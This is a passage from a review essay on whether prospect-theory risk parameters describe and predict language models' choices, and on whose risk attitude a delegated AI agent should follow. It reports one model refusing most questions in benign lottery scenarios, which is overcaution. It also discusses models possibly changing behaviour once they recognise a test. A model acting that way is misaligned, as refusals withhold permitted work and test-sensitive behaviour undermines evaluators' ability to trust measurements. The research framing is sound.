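| λ (loss aversion) | −0.55 | −0.46 | −0.68 | −0.30 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o took more risk for gains and less for losses when the prompt gave it a more open personality, as in some studies of people. However, no personality prompt made it risk-seeking for gains or risk-averse for losses. The pattern did not appear in GPT-4 Turbo, where each extra level of openness lowered α by about 0.10, compared with an increase of about 0.04 in GPT-4o.

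The results for GPT-4 Turbo were more orderly within the low levels and within the high levels than across the two groups. The low and high levels used different adjectives, such as "socially conservative" for low openness and "socially progressive" for high openness. The model may have responded to particular words without treating the levels as steps on one scale.

All five traits correlated significantly with loss aversion (λ), agreeableness most strongly. The correlations measure how consistently loss aversion changed with each trait, but not by how much. Still, a company that describes its agent as warm and cooperative just to set its tone might also change how the agent weighs losses. The company would see this as instability, even though the model had responded to an instruction.

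Personas often include an instruction about risk as well as a description. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each session lasted up to 50 rounds, and the model could stop at any time. As the poor person, it played an average of 37.4 rounds per session. As the rich person, it placed 16 bets in total across 150 sessions.

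Dubedy explains this with prospect theory, arguing that the poor persona takes risks because it is in a position of loss. But the prompt told the rich persona to "avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to "take calculated risks". Dubedy correctly replies that the instructions did not specify such long sessions or such consistent risk-seeking, but a model can follow an instruction more strongly than its author intended. Swapping the two personas' goals would show whether the wealth or the goal was responsible.

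*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) interprets personas more cautiously, as strong instructions about what to do rather than evidence of stable preferences. In a simulated race to develop AI, where players traded safety for speed, switching from the least to the most risk-tolerant persona raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 human players, scores on an earlier risk task had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015).

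### Steering with examples and training

Telling a model to be cautious doesn't specify how cautious it should be. Wang, Li and Chen first tried to specify this with examples. They used a target utility function to generate choices between lotteries, put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt and asked the models to choose in the same way. Neither adding more examples nor changing the prompting strategy made the models' choices on new lotteries match the target's more closely.

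Training on such choices worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the target's choice, while direct preference optimisation taught it to make that choice more likely relative to the rejected option. The second method matched the target more often in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and utility function.

One target used prospect theory's value function with the 1992 medians for α, β and λ. After direct preference optimisation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the target's simulated choices on 92.6% of new lotteries. The target function itself could predict only 94.7% of these choices, because they included some randomness. The target did not weight probabilities, so the experiment does not show that training can give a model a particular probability weighting curve. A high match rate also does not guarantee that the model has the intended parameters, since different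 parameters predict the same choice on many lotteries. Refitting the theory to the trained model's choices would be a stricter check.

The trained attitude partly carried over to a new format. When choosing among four lotteries instead of two, the same Llama model matched the prospect theory target 72.7% of the time, against 25% for random guessing and a ceiling of 83.9%. The training had consisted mostly of financial lotteries, and on a questionnaire about everyday risks, models trained towards different attitudes differed most on financial questions and much less on health, ethics or recreation.

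## Whether the parameters carry over to other stakes, domains and real tasks

Researchers usually measure a model's risk attitude on small, hypothetical gambles, but a principal may want it to make much larger, real decisions, such as how to invest a pension fund. If the value function is a power function and the reference point is zero, cumulative prospect theory predicts that changing only the stakes will leave the risk premium the same as a percentage of expected value. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the stakes from $10 to $10 million, this percentage changed in four leading models.

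### Why the premium should not depend on the stakes

Suppose a gamble has the gains *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with decision weights π₁ to πₙ. Its certainty equivalent (CE) is

CE = (π₁*x*₁^α + … + πₙ*x*ₙ^α)^(1/α).

Now multiply every payoff by a positive number *k*. The probabilities and the order of the outcomes stay the same, so the decision weights do too. Each value (*kx*)^α equals *k*^α × *x*^α, so the whole sum grows by a factor of *k*^α. The new certainty equivalent is therefore

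(*k*^α)^(1/α) × CE = *k* × CE.

The EV also grows by a factor of *k*, so the premium, (EV − CE)/EV, does not change. The same is true of gambles with only losses, and of gambles that mix gains and losses if α equals β.

For example, the theory gives someone with the median parameters from 1992 a risk premium of 9.5% on a 50:50 gamble between $5 and $15, and the same premium on one between $5 million and $15 million.

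### From $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles of this shape, which paid either half or one and a half times their expected value. At each level of stakes, they compared the gamble with each of 41 sure amounts 50 times.

| Model | Premium at an EV of $10 | Premium at an EV of $10 million | Weight of the 50% chance at $10 | Weight of the 50% chance at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
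| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.50 | 0.42 |

All premiums are approximate. The last two columns show the weight that a model with a linear value function would have to give the 50% chance of the higher payoff. Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at all stakes.

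Curvature alone cannot explain the largest premiums. Without probability weighting, lowering α from 1 towards 0 raises the premium on these gambles from 0% to at most 13.4%. At its premium of 24%, Sonnet 5 would give up $2.4 million of expected payoff to avoid the largest gamble.

Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The models may have learned the pattern from people, who did the same in a well-known experiment with real payoffs. Safety training may also have taught them to be more careful when a decision has larger consequences.

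A second experiment by the same researchers covered a smaller range of stakes and produced different results. Each gamble below paid either nothing or twice its expected value.

| Model | Premium at an EV of $4 | Premium at an EV of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31% | 68% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 14% |
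| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 5% |

Llama 4 Maverick had not responded to a millionfold increase in the stakes, but here its risk premium more than doubled when they rose fiftyfold. Qwen3-8B had also been close to risk-neutral, but here it took every sure amount on offer, so its certainty equivalent could not be measured. Sol and Gemini switched at the first offer below the expected value whatever the stakes, so their 5% premium may only reflect the spacing of the offers.

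Llama's written reasoning suggests an explanation. Mikaelson and colleagues report that the model described the decision-maker's attitude to risk as unknown, then assumed risk neutrality at some stakes and risk aversion at others. If this reasoning accurately describes how Llama chose, no single value function produced its choices.

Probability weighting explains GLM-5.2's results at an EV of $4 better than a curved value function does. Its CE lay about a third of the way from the worst outcome to the best, both for the wide gamble in the table and for a narrow one whose outcomes were only 15% above and below its EV. A chooser with a straight value function who treats a 50% chance of the better outcome as about 33% would produce this result. Curvature alone would not, because it has little effect on narrow gambles, and even with α close to 0 the narrow gamble's CE would be at least 46% of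 the way up.

At an expected value of $200, GLM-5.2's certainty equivalent was only 16% to 19% of the way from the gamble's lower outcome to its higher one. The rise in stakes therefore appears to have changed the weight of a 50% chance, which in prospect theory does not depend on the size of the prize.

### Ways to repair the theory

Replacing the power function with an exponential value function would make the premium rise with the stakes, but much too quickly. If we choose the exponential function's parameter to match Opus 5's 5% premium at $10, it predicts a premium of 33% at $100 and 48% at $1,000. If we match the 15% premium at $10 million instead, the predicted premium at $10 is practically zero. A function with more parameters could make the premium rise more slowly, but fitting the extra parameters would take data at many levels of stakes, and predictions outside the tested range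 would depend heavily on the formula.

Another possibility is to move the reference point. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol has an α of 0.40, no probability weighting, and adds each payoff to an existing $100,000. Its premium would then be about 0% at $10, 4% at $100,000 and 8% at $10 million, which matches the measurements at both ends. But this amounts to valuing total wealth, the assumption that prospect theory was meant to replace. Sol also has no wealth, so the $100,000 is chosen only to make the formula fit.

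If α equals β, the proof still holds for a reference point that moves with the gamble, such as its worst outcome, because the reference point grows by the same factor as the payoffs. If the reference point lies between the two outcomes, the proof fails with even a small difference between α and β. For example, if β exceeds α by 0.05, losses count for twice as much relative to gains when the stakes rise from $10 to $10 million, because 1,000,000^0.05 is about 2. A difference of 0.05 would be hard to detect in an experiment with small stakes.

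Finally, a researcher could let the weighting curve change with the stakes. The model could then fit almost any result, but a curve measured on small gambles would no longer predict anything about large ones.

A simpler option is for deployers to test the model at the stakes they plan to delegate. The payoffs in these tests are hypothetical, so asking about $10 million costs no more than asking about $10. This does not help if the domain matters as well.

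### Realistic scenarios

Mikaelson and colleagues also placed 50:50 gambles in thirteen short scenarios. Six were about human affairs, such as choosing a crop during a drought or a curriculum for a school district, and seven were about an AI system's own situation, such as its computing power or its freedom to act without human review. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Claude Opus 5 had a risk premium of more than 20% in six of the thirteen scenarios.

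The count of six depends partly on the numbers in the scenarios. In the school scenario, average test scores would be either 58 or 82, so even a chooser who always assumed the worst would have a premium of only 17%. The researchers therefore also measured where each CE lay between the worst and best outcomes, and compared this with the same model's result on a bare gamble of similar size and spread. By that measure, the story made Opus 5 more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios. It changed the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro only in a scenario about a pension fund, and did not clearly change Sonnet 5's choices in any scenario.

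Results on bare gambles carry over better for these newer models than for their predecessors. Across 21 tests (the thirteen scenarios and eight versions of the token gamble), context changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. But the newer models are predictable mainly because they follow expected value, and a deployer can predict that behavior without prospect theory.

No scenario turned a risk-averse model into a clearly risk-seeking one. This evidence for a consistent attitude is weaker than it seems, because all the gambles had even odds and none involved losing money. Prospect theory predicts risk-seeking mainly for small chances of a gain and large chances of a loss.

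The scenarios also show that a researcher can easily mistake a model's lack of interest in an outcome for risk aversion. Opus 5 was most cautious about a gamble that would let an AI system make either 10 or 80 of every 100 decisions without human review. The story lowered its CE by about 31 decisions, almost to the worst outcome. In one answer, it chose a guaranteed 14 decisions over the gamble, which averaged 45, and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake.

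If that explanation is right, the choice may have nothing to do with risk. A chooser who prefers more oversight would also take a guaranteed 14 over a guaranteed 80. Researchers could check this by offering Opus 5 both amounts as guaranteed outcomes. Until they do, fitting a value function to this scenario would assume that more autonomy is better, contrary to the model's answer.

In the pension scenario, the model chose between a fund with a guaranteed return and one that would earn either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. In one of its answers, Sol took a guaranteed 5.5%, although the risky fund had an expected return of 7% a year. After ten years, $1 would have grown to $1.71 in the safe fund and to an average of $2.16 in the risky one, so this choice gave up 21% of the expected final value.

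Even the meaning of "risk-neutral" is unclear here. A model that averages the annual returns should switch to the guaranteed return at 7%, while one that averages the final amounts should switch at 8%, because the good outcome benefits more from compounding. Choosing a guaranteed 7.5% therefore looks risk-neutral by the first calculation and risk-averse by the second.

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave opposite answers when the safe fund offered 5%. In one, it took the guaranteed return to protect the teachers from a decade of 2% returns. In another, it chose the risky fund because pension plans usually assume a return of 6.5% to 7.5%, so a guaranteed 5% would make a shortfall certain. In both, it was trying to keep the fund able to pay its pensions, but it treated 5% as too low only in the second.

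Claude Opus 5.5 poses a more basic problem because it often refuses to choose. It refused 70% of the questions in the scenarios about AI systems and 33% in those about human affairs, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none. Prospect theory ranks the options on offer, so it cannot represent a refusal to choose.

### Thresholds

The pension answers depended on a minimum that the prompt did not state. When Mikaelson and colleagues did state one, such as the level at which regulators would seize a bank, some models seemed to treat it as an absolute limit.

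A rule of this kind can make fitted parameters misleading. Suppose an agent must keep at least 50 units of some supply and follows the rule "never risk falling below the minimum". It can choose either a sure amount or a gamble that leaves it with 20 or 100 units with equal probability. It takes any sure amount of 50 or more, but gambles if the sure amount is 49, because only the gamble could meet the minimum. Its certainty equivalent for the gamble is therefore 50.

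Without probability weighting, a researcher would fit an α of 0.35 to this CE. If the minimum rises to 55, so does the CE, and the fitted α becomes 0.67. The agent now looks less risk-averse, although it follows the same rule with a stricter minimum.

Prospect theory can represent part of this behaviour by placing the reference point at the minimum, but it would treat a shortfall of one unit as a small loss. An agent with the 1992 parameters would accept a certain 49 units, one below the minimum, to avoid a possible shortfall of 30, whereas an agent with the absolute rule would gamble. Researchers can distinguish the two by offering sure amounts just below the minimum.

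### The case for a stable attitude

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that some models have a risk attitude that carries over between domains. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks:

- fly a drone through obstacles in a hidden, changing wind
- watch a simulated patient's vital signs and decide how urgently the patient needs care
- divide a portfolio among three assets after seeing their recent prices

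In each task, the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. The researchers scored the decision on a five-point scale from most cautious to boldest and fitted a curve that predicts it from the rating. The curve's average height measures how bold the participant is at a given level of perceived danger, and its slope measures how strongly the decision responds to perceived danger.

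The table ranks the models by average height, from 1 for the most cautious to 6 for the boldest.

| Model | Drone | Patients and portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 |

The patient and portfolio rankings are identical, so they share a column. The drone ranking has a correlation of only 0.33 with that ranking, which could easily be chance with six models. Without Grok 4, all three rankings are identical.

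Leaving out an exception after seeing the results usually exaggerates a pattern, but chance is still an unlikely explanation here. If the three rankings were random, there would be at most a 1 in 2,400 chance of their agreeing perfectly after we removed whichever model fitted worst. The bigger problem is that a deployer who has tested a new model in one domain can't know whether it will behave like the five or like Grok 4.

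Repeating the same test may give some warning that a model's ranking will not carry over. At similar danger ratings, Grok 4 made its most common decision about patients only 66% of the time, compared with at least 91% for the other models. But this signal is unreliable, since Gemini 3 Pro was consistent only 70% of the time with the portfolio and still kept its place in the ranking.

The slope of the curve did not carry over, so a model that responded sharply to danger in one task did not necessarily do so in another. This limits what the ranking can predict, because two models can be equally bold on average while one becomes cautious at a danger rating of 30 and the other only at 80.

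Sun and colleagues created the five categories for the drone and portfolio tasks by grouping all the participants' decisions, so a model's score shows how bold it was compared with the others, not whether it took too much risk. Participants also rated the drone's environment after flying through it. A participant that flew recklessly and hit several walls might then rate the environment as more dangerous, which would make its earlier decisions look even bolder.

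### A stable ranking with unstable parameters

Sun and colleagues' result is compatible with the scaling prediction failing. In the $10 to $10 million experiment, Sonnet 5 was the most cautious of the four leading models at both stakes, Sol was the least cautious, and Opus 5 and Gemini were in between. The ranking stayed the same although every premium rose by 8 to 14 percentage points. A researcher who fitted parameters at $10 would have predicted the ranking at $10 million but got all four premiums wrong.

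The ranking of models by caution can also change between settings. Sonnet 5 had a higher premium than Opus 5 throughout the stakes experiment, but Opus 5 was much more cautious across the realistic scenarios. A deployer who chose Sonnet 5 for its caution in the stakes experiment could have ended up with the less cautious model.

### From answers to actions

The most direct test of transfer would fit prospect theory to a model's lottery choices, then use the parameters to predict its choices as an agent. The closest studies examine other preferences or specify the model's risk attitude in the prompt.

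*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated the weight three open models give to their own payoff, a partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It did this once from 15 sets of questions, ten established and five written for the study, and again from games in which the model played up to five rounds with a scripted partner.

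All three models valued a partner's money about as much as their own when answering the questions, but gave it almost no weight when playing the games. The preferences estimated from the questions therefore predicted lower payoffs for the models than they earned in the last round of the games. Abels and colleagues looked at the last round because there were no later rounds to plan for, so differences in planning can't explain the gap.

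More encouragingly, they found that estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. This suggests that preferences may carry over better between similar tasks than from questions to tasks. But even explicit instructions had different effects in different games. When models were instructed to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment (1 would be perfect compliance) averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

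These results do not show whether risk attitudes carry over, because the fitted model values money in proportion to its amount, which assumes risk neutrality. In one game, players could lose part of their money if their joint contribution was too small. A risk-averse player would contribute more to avoid the loss. But contributions also helped the environment, so the fit could have counted caution as environmental concern.

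A good fit to one kind of choice can also fail to predict behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports utilities fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the preferred outcomes then failed to work as incentives. Predicting choices between new gambles is a good test of whether a theory describes how a model chooses between gambles, but it can't show that the model will act the same way on real tasks.

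In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their behaviour when they are not told how to act. They point out that most earlier studies did tell models how to act, and so could not distinguish a model's preferences from its ability to follow instructions. Mikaelson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models' stated preferences are not strongly correlated with their behaviour as agents.

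An agent's preferences can affect how hard it works on a task. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it, even though the recipient had no bearing on how to do the task.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, ran the test closest to a delegated financial decision. They simulated a year of trading in five US stocks with four older models, including GPT-4o mini. Each model controlled 32 agents, half of which had a prompt describing them as loss-averse. Every ten trading days, an agent could switch between trading based on price patterns and trading based on companies' financial accounts.

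Li and colleagues gave an agent a higher loss-aversion score if it kept its trading style after its returns fell. Depending on the model, an agent with a loss-aversion prompt outscored one without it in 76% to 84% of pairs, where 50% would mean no effect. Prompts for three other traits, such as following the crowd, mostly had no reliable effect. The two exceptions had *p*-values of 0.04, which is weak evidence among sixteen tests.

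This shows that a prompt can have a lasting effect on an agent's behaviour, but not that a loss-aversion parameter (λ) measured on lotteries would predict that behaviour. λ does not measure an agent's tendency to keep a losing strategy. If every option involves a loss, λ cancels out, and the agent's decision to stay would have to come from a curved value function or the choice of reference point. The score also counted any fall in returns as a loss, so an agent that earned 3% and then 2% could score as loss-averse without having lost money.

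### When the model knows it is a test

Lottery questions look like tests, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about hypothetical situations may be especially unreliable if it can tell the situation is artificial. People tend to be more risk-averse with real money than in hypothetical choices, so a model that has learned from people might behave differently once it believes its decisions have consequences.

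The researchers told models that the tokens they won would determine something else, such as the number of processors available to an AI system. Of 42 usable comparisons with the original gamble, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards more caution. The largest reliable change lowered the certainty equivalent by about 1.2 tokens, or 12% of the expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to the described stakes at all. The researchers did not try to convince the models that the consequences were real, so the experiment shows only how the models respond to a description of higher stakes.

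One of the sentences added to the prompt in the stability tests was "This is part of an AI safety evaluation." The reported effects for Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 are tiny, but they leave out the most extreme fifth of the sentences, which could include this one. They are therefore weak evidence that recognizing a test doesn't change the models' choices. The original prompt also announced a "choice game", so the models could probably tell that it was a test even without the added sentence.

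Measuring the risk attitude in the task itself may work better. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how likely the possible outcomes are and what it would decide, then estimate the utilities that best explain its decisions. A deployer could do the same with decisions from an agent's ordinary work, which would look less like a test to the model.

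However, this method assumes that the agent weights probabilities as stated, so if the agent overweights a small risk, the fit would overestimate how much the loss itself matters to the agent. To separate the two effects, the deployer would need the agent's decisions about the same loss at several probabilities.

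## Whose risk attitude an agent should act on

Prospect theory describes someone who bears the results of their own choices. In a delegated decision, the agent chooses but the principal bears the result, so someone has to decide whose attitude to risk the agent should act on. Some language models choose more cautiously when a person bears the outcome, while others choose the same way regardless of who bears it. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right.

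### Models choosing for themselves and for others

Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a 50% chance of 20 tokens in three versions, in which the model played for itself, for a human user or for another AI. In the last two versions, it had to estimate what the user or the other AI would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents (CEs) in tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
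|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

The first five models were reliably more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Llama's shift may only reflect how it broke ties, which can put a risk-neutral model's certainty equivalent at either 9.5 or 10.5. Ties can't explain the results for Kimi, GLM and Opus. When Kimi chose for a person, for example, it usually preferred a sure 8 tokens to a gamble worth 10 on average.

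A single set of parameters therefore cannot describe a model whose risk attitude changes when it plays for a person instead of itself. If curvature alone explains Kimi's choices, its α is about 0.94 when it plays for itself and 0.73 when it plays for a person. The choices would fit equally well if Kimi instead gave a 50% chance a weight of 0.48 when playing for itself and 0.39 when playing for a person.

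More models showed the difference when the tokens were worth money. When each of the person's tokens was worth $10, seven of the nine models were more cautious than they had been with their own worthless tokens. These included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, which had treated everyone alike when the tokens were worth nothing, but GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't change.

The extra caution may be a reasonable estimate of what people want. The median parameters from 1992 give this gamble a certainty equivalent of about 7.5 tokens, close to Kimi's and Opus's answers for a person. But Mikaelson and colleagues mention no details about the user, so the models could probably only estimate what people in general prefer. A risk-neutral principal would give up two tokens on average each time Kimi took a sure 8 for them instead of the gamble.

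The models may instead have followed a rule, such as "be careful with other people's money", without estimating anyone's preferences. Researchers could test this by telling a model that the user is risk-neutral. A model that estimates preferences should then accept the gamble more often, while one that follows the rule should remain cautious.

### People choosing for others

People do not consistently become more cautious when they choose for someone else. Mikaelson and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues for the finding that they often but not always do. Thoma's survey of the philosophical debate, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2023), draws on a 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found shifts towards caution in some contexts and towards risk in others. It also found that people's predictions of what others will choose are "relatively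 unrelated" to the choices they make for them.

A model that can predict a principal's choices may still choose differently on the principal's behalf, so researchers testing AI agents should measure both the model's predictions and its choices.

Ola Andersson and colleagues' *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (2016) reports an experiment with real payments on a sample of the Danish population. When no option could lose money, people made the same choices for others as for themselves. When losses were possible, they took more risk for others, which suggests they were less loss-averse with someone else's money.

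The token gamble carried no possible loss, so several models became more cautious in the kind of choice where Andersson and colleagues found no difference in people. Nobody has yet reported an equivalent test with possible losses for these models. Even in people, the result could mean either that someone choosing for another person neglects how much a loss will hurt that person, or that they see the decision more clearly because the loss is not their own.

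### The case for following the principal

Thoma gives the example of a patient with two possible treatments. The first would shorten the patient's life by two years for certain. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length. The patient values every year equally. The second treatment has an expected loss of 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it. A patient with the median weighting from 1992 would treat the 10% chance as 17%. The second treatment would then seem as bad as losing about 3.1 years for certain, so this patient would choose the first.

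Suppose someone else has to decide for the cautious patient. One argument for choosing the first treatment is that we should do what is in the patient's interest, and a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in their interest. Another is that respecting people's autonomy means choosing as they would choose for themselves. By either argument, an agent should also follow its principal's loss aversion, and turn down a coin toss that could win $150 or lose $100 if the principal would.

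According to Thoma, both arguments depend on what a risk attitude is. Suppose the decision-maker picks the risky treatment, and the patient is lucky and loses no years of life. If the patient dislikes risk for its own sake, the decision-maker has still imposed something the patient did not want. If the patient's caution was only a strategy for keeping as many years as possible, the patient got everything they cared about. Following that strategy may then matter no more than following someone's habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces. A cautious person might even want someone bolder to act for them.

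Those who think an agent should act on its principal's risk attitude can reply that the attitude may be part of the principal's character, or resemble a resolution about how to live. Thoma also notes that a proxy who accepts instructions seems to take on an obligation to carry them out. The obligation argument is persuasive when an AI agent has a written instruction such as "never risk more than 5% of the account", but less so when the agent has only inferred an attitude from the principal's past trades.

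A principal may also have no single risk attitude for an agent to follow. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a client who prefers safe investments in the short term but also wants to avoid retiring with too little. Choosing the safe investment every time makes retiring with too little more likely. An adviser who wants to follow the client has to decide which preference to act on, and the client's choices alone may not determine which.

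### The case for correcting the principal

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001) proposed a way to keep a person's values while removing their distortions. They assumed that expected utility theory is the right standard for making decisions, even though people often depart from it. Anyone who estimates people's utility as if they followed the theory will mistake some of their distortions for values.

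Suppose a principal finds a sure $37 as good as a 50% chance of $100. Under the standard method, $37 then has half the utility of $100, which implies an α of about 0.7. But if the principal gives the 50% chance a weight of only 0.42, part of their caution comes from the weighting, and α is 0.88. Bleichrodt and colleagues would choose for the principal using the corrected utility and the true probabilities.

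The table compares three agents acting for a principal who has the 1992 median parameters. The correcting agent removes probability weighting and loss aversion but keeps α and β at 0.88.

| Decision | Follows the principal | Corrects the principal | Maximises expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount as good as a 50% chance of $100 | $37 | $45 | $50 |
| Smallest acceptable prize in a 50:50 gamble that could lose $100 | $274 | $100 | $100 |
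| Highest price for removing a 5% chance of losing $100 | $8.26 | $3.32 | $5 |

Copying the principal's weighting can be expensive over many decisions, as the insurance example showed. But correcting the weighting can also go wrong. In the last row, the corrected agent would refuse insurance sold at the expected loss, because β is still below 1 and makes large losses seem less than proportionally bad. The agent's designer has to decide whether that curvature is one of the principal's values or another distortion.

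The philosopher Lara Buchak challenges the assumption that weighting is a mistake. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, in which people may rationally care more about what happens in the worst cases. The chooser starts with the worst outcome, which is guaranteed as a minimum, and adds each possible improvement. A risk function *r* converts the probability of getting an improvement into its weight. With outcomes ranked from worst (*x*₁) to best (*x*ₙ), the value is

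*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of getting at least *x*ᵢ. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak uses *r*(*p*) = *p*² as an example of a risk-avoidant attitude. For the patient, the worst outcome of the risky treatment is losing 18 years, and there is a 90% chance of doing 18 years better. Since 0.9² is 0.81, the treatment is worth −18 + 0.81 × 18, or about −3.4 years, and the patient takes the certain loss of two.

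Mathematically, *r* works much like prospect theory's weighting function for gains, but Buchak treats it as a measure of the importance a person gives to outcomes, not as a mistaken belief about the odds. A patient may know that the chance is 10% and still give more importance to avoiding the loss of 18 years. Buchak sees no reason why everyone should give equally likely outcomes equal importance. If Buchak is right, Bleichrodt and colleagues' method would remove a legitimate part of what the patient wants.

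This defence covers only part of prospect theory. Risk-weighted expected utility has no reference point, so it does not justify counting a loss more heavily just because the outcome falls below the purchase price. People may also distort probabilities by mistake, and we can't tell from a fitted γ whether a particular person's weighting is an attitude or an error.

Oprea's riskless "mirrors" could help show whether the patient's risk attitude reflects a preference or a miscalculation. If the patient also judges a certain loss of "10% of 18 years" to be as bad as losing 3.1 years, they are having trouble with the calculation. An agent could also show the principal how much they would lose over many decisions by keeping their attitude, and ask whether they still want to keep it. Bleichrodt and colleagues offered their correction for cases where nobody can go back to the person and discuss their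 inconsistent answers, but an AI agent usually can.

### When the agent does not know the principal's attitude

An agent must sometimes act before it has learned anything about its principal. Buchak illustrates the problem with an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat relieves a spasm but causes intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice does nothing for a spasm and slightly relieves a pulled muscle. You might reasonably risk heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance.

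The general rule is to follow the risk attitude of the person you are deciding for if you know it, and otherwise to use the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. Even if most people would take a risk, that does not make it acceptable to take it for someone else if a sizeable minority would refuse it. Tastes are different, because if you don't know whether someone prefers chocolate or vanilla ice cream, you may go by what most people like.

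Buchak bases this on what we owe people when things turn out badly. Whenever another choice would have turned out better, the decision-maker has to justify theirs, and a worse outcome needs a stronger justification. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor answer to someone in intense pain. If the decision-maker uses the most cautious reasonable attitude, nobody can reasonably complain that the choice was too risky.

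Under this rule, acting on an accurate estimate of the average person's risk attitude is not cautious enough, because many people are more cautious than average. The rule could also require far more caution than any of the nine models showed. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² counts as reasonable and each token is equally valuable, the agent should take any sure amount above 5 tokens instead of the token gamble.

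Thoma objects that Buchak does not explain why people can fault a decision-maker for too much risk but not for too much caution. The argument about justification is an attempt to explain this, but it rests on the intuition that worse outcomes need more justification. Someone whose agent kept their savings in cash for 30 years could also feel they deserve a justification.

Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to take extra risk on another person's behalf, even when doing so lowers the expected value. This is easiest to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. If the safe option would leave them without a minimally decent life, a long shot may be their only chance of one.

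A defender of the cautious default could answer that such cases are exceptions, and that the principal can always tell the agent to take more risk. That answer is weaker when the principal never learns which opportunities the agent passed over. Buchak (2026) has since proposed a framework that covers both known and unknown risk attitudes, based on the similarity between taking risks for one person and distributing benefits among many people.

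### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these questions to AI agents by distinguishing proxy agents from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy agent acts in its user's name, as an assistant does when it sends emails and arranges meetings. It should copy the user's risk attitude, because other people will treat its actions as the user's own. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developer can set its risk attitude or offer a choice of several.

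Such a choice might resemble choosing an investment portfolio. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab with estimates of how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Customers can compare these figures without knowing anything about α or λ.

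The two roles can overlap. A trading agent looks like a tool when it searches for opportunities, but it places orders in the customer's name and may be following the customer's written instructions. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe compromises, such as an agent that follows its user except when the user's attitude is unreasonable. For example, a self-driving car should not drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit just because its owner would. Such exceptions protect other people as well as the user. Deciding what counts as unreasonable is difficult when only the user's own money is at stake.

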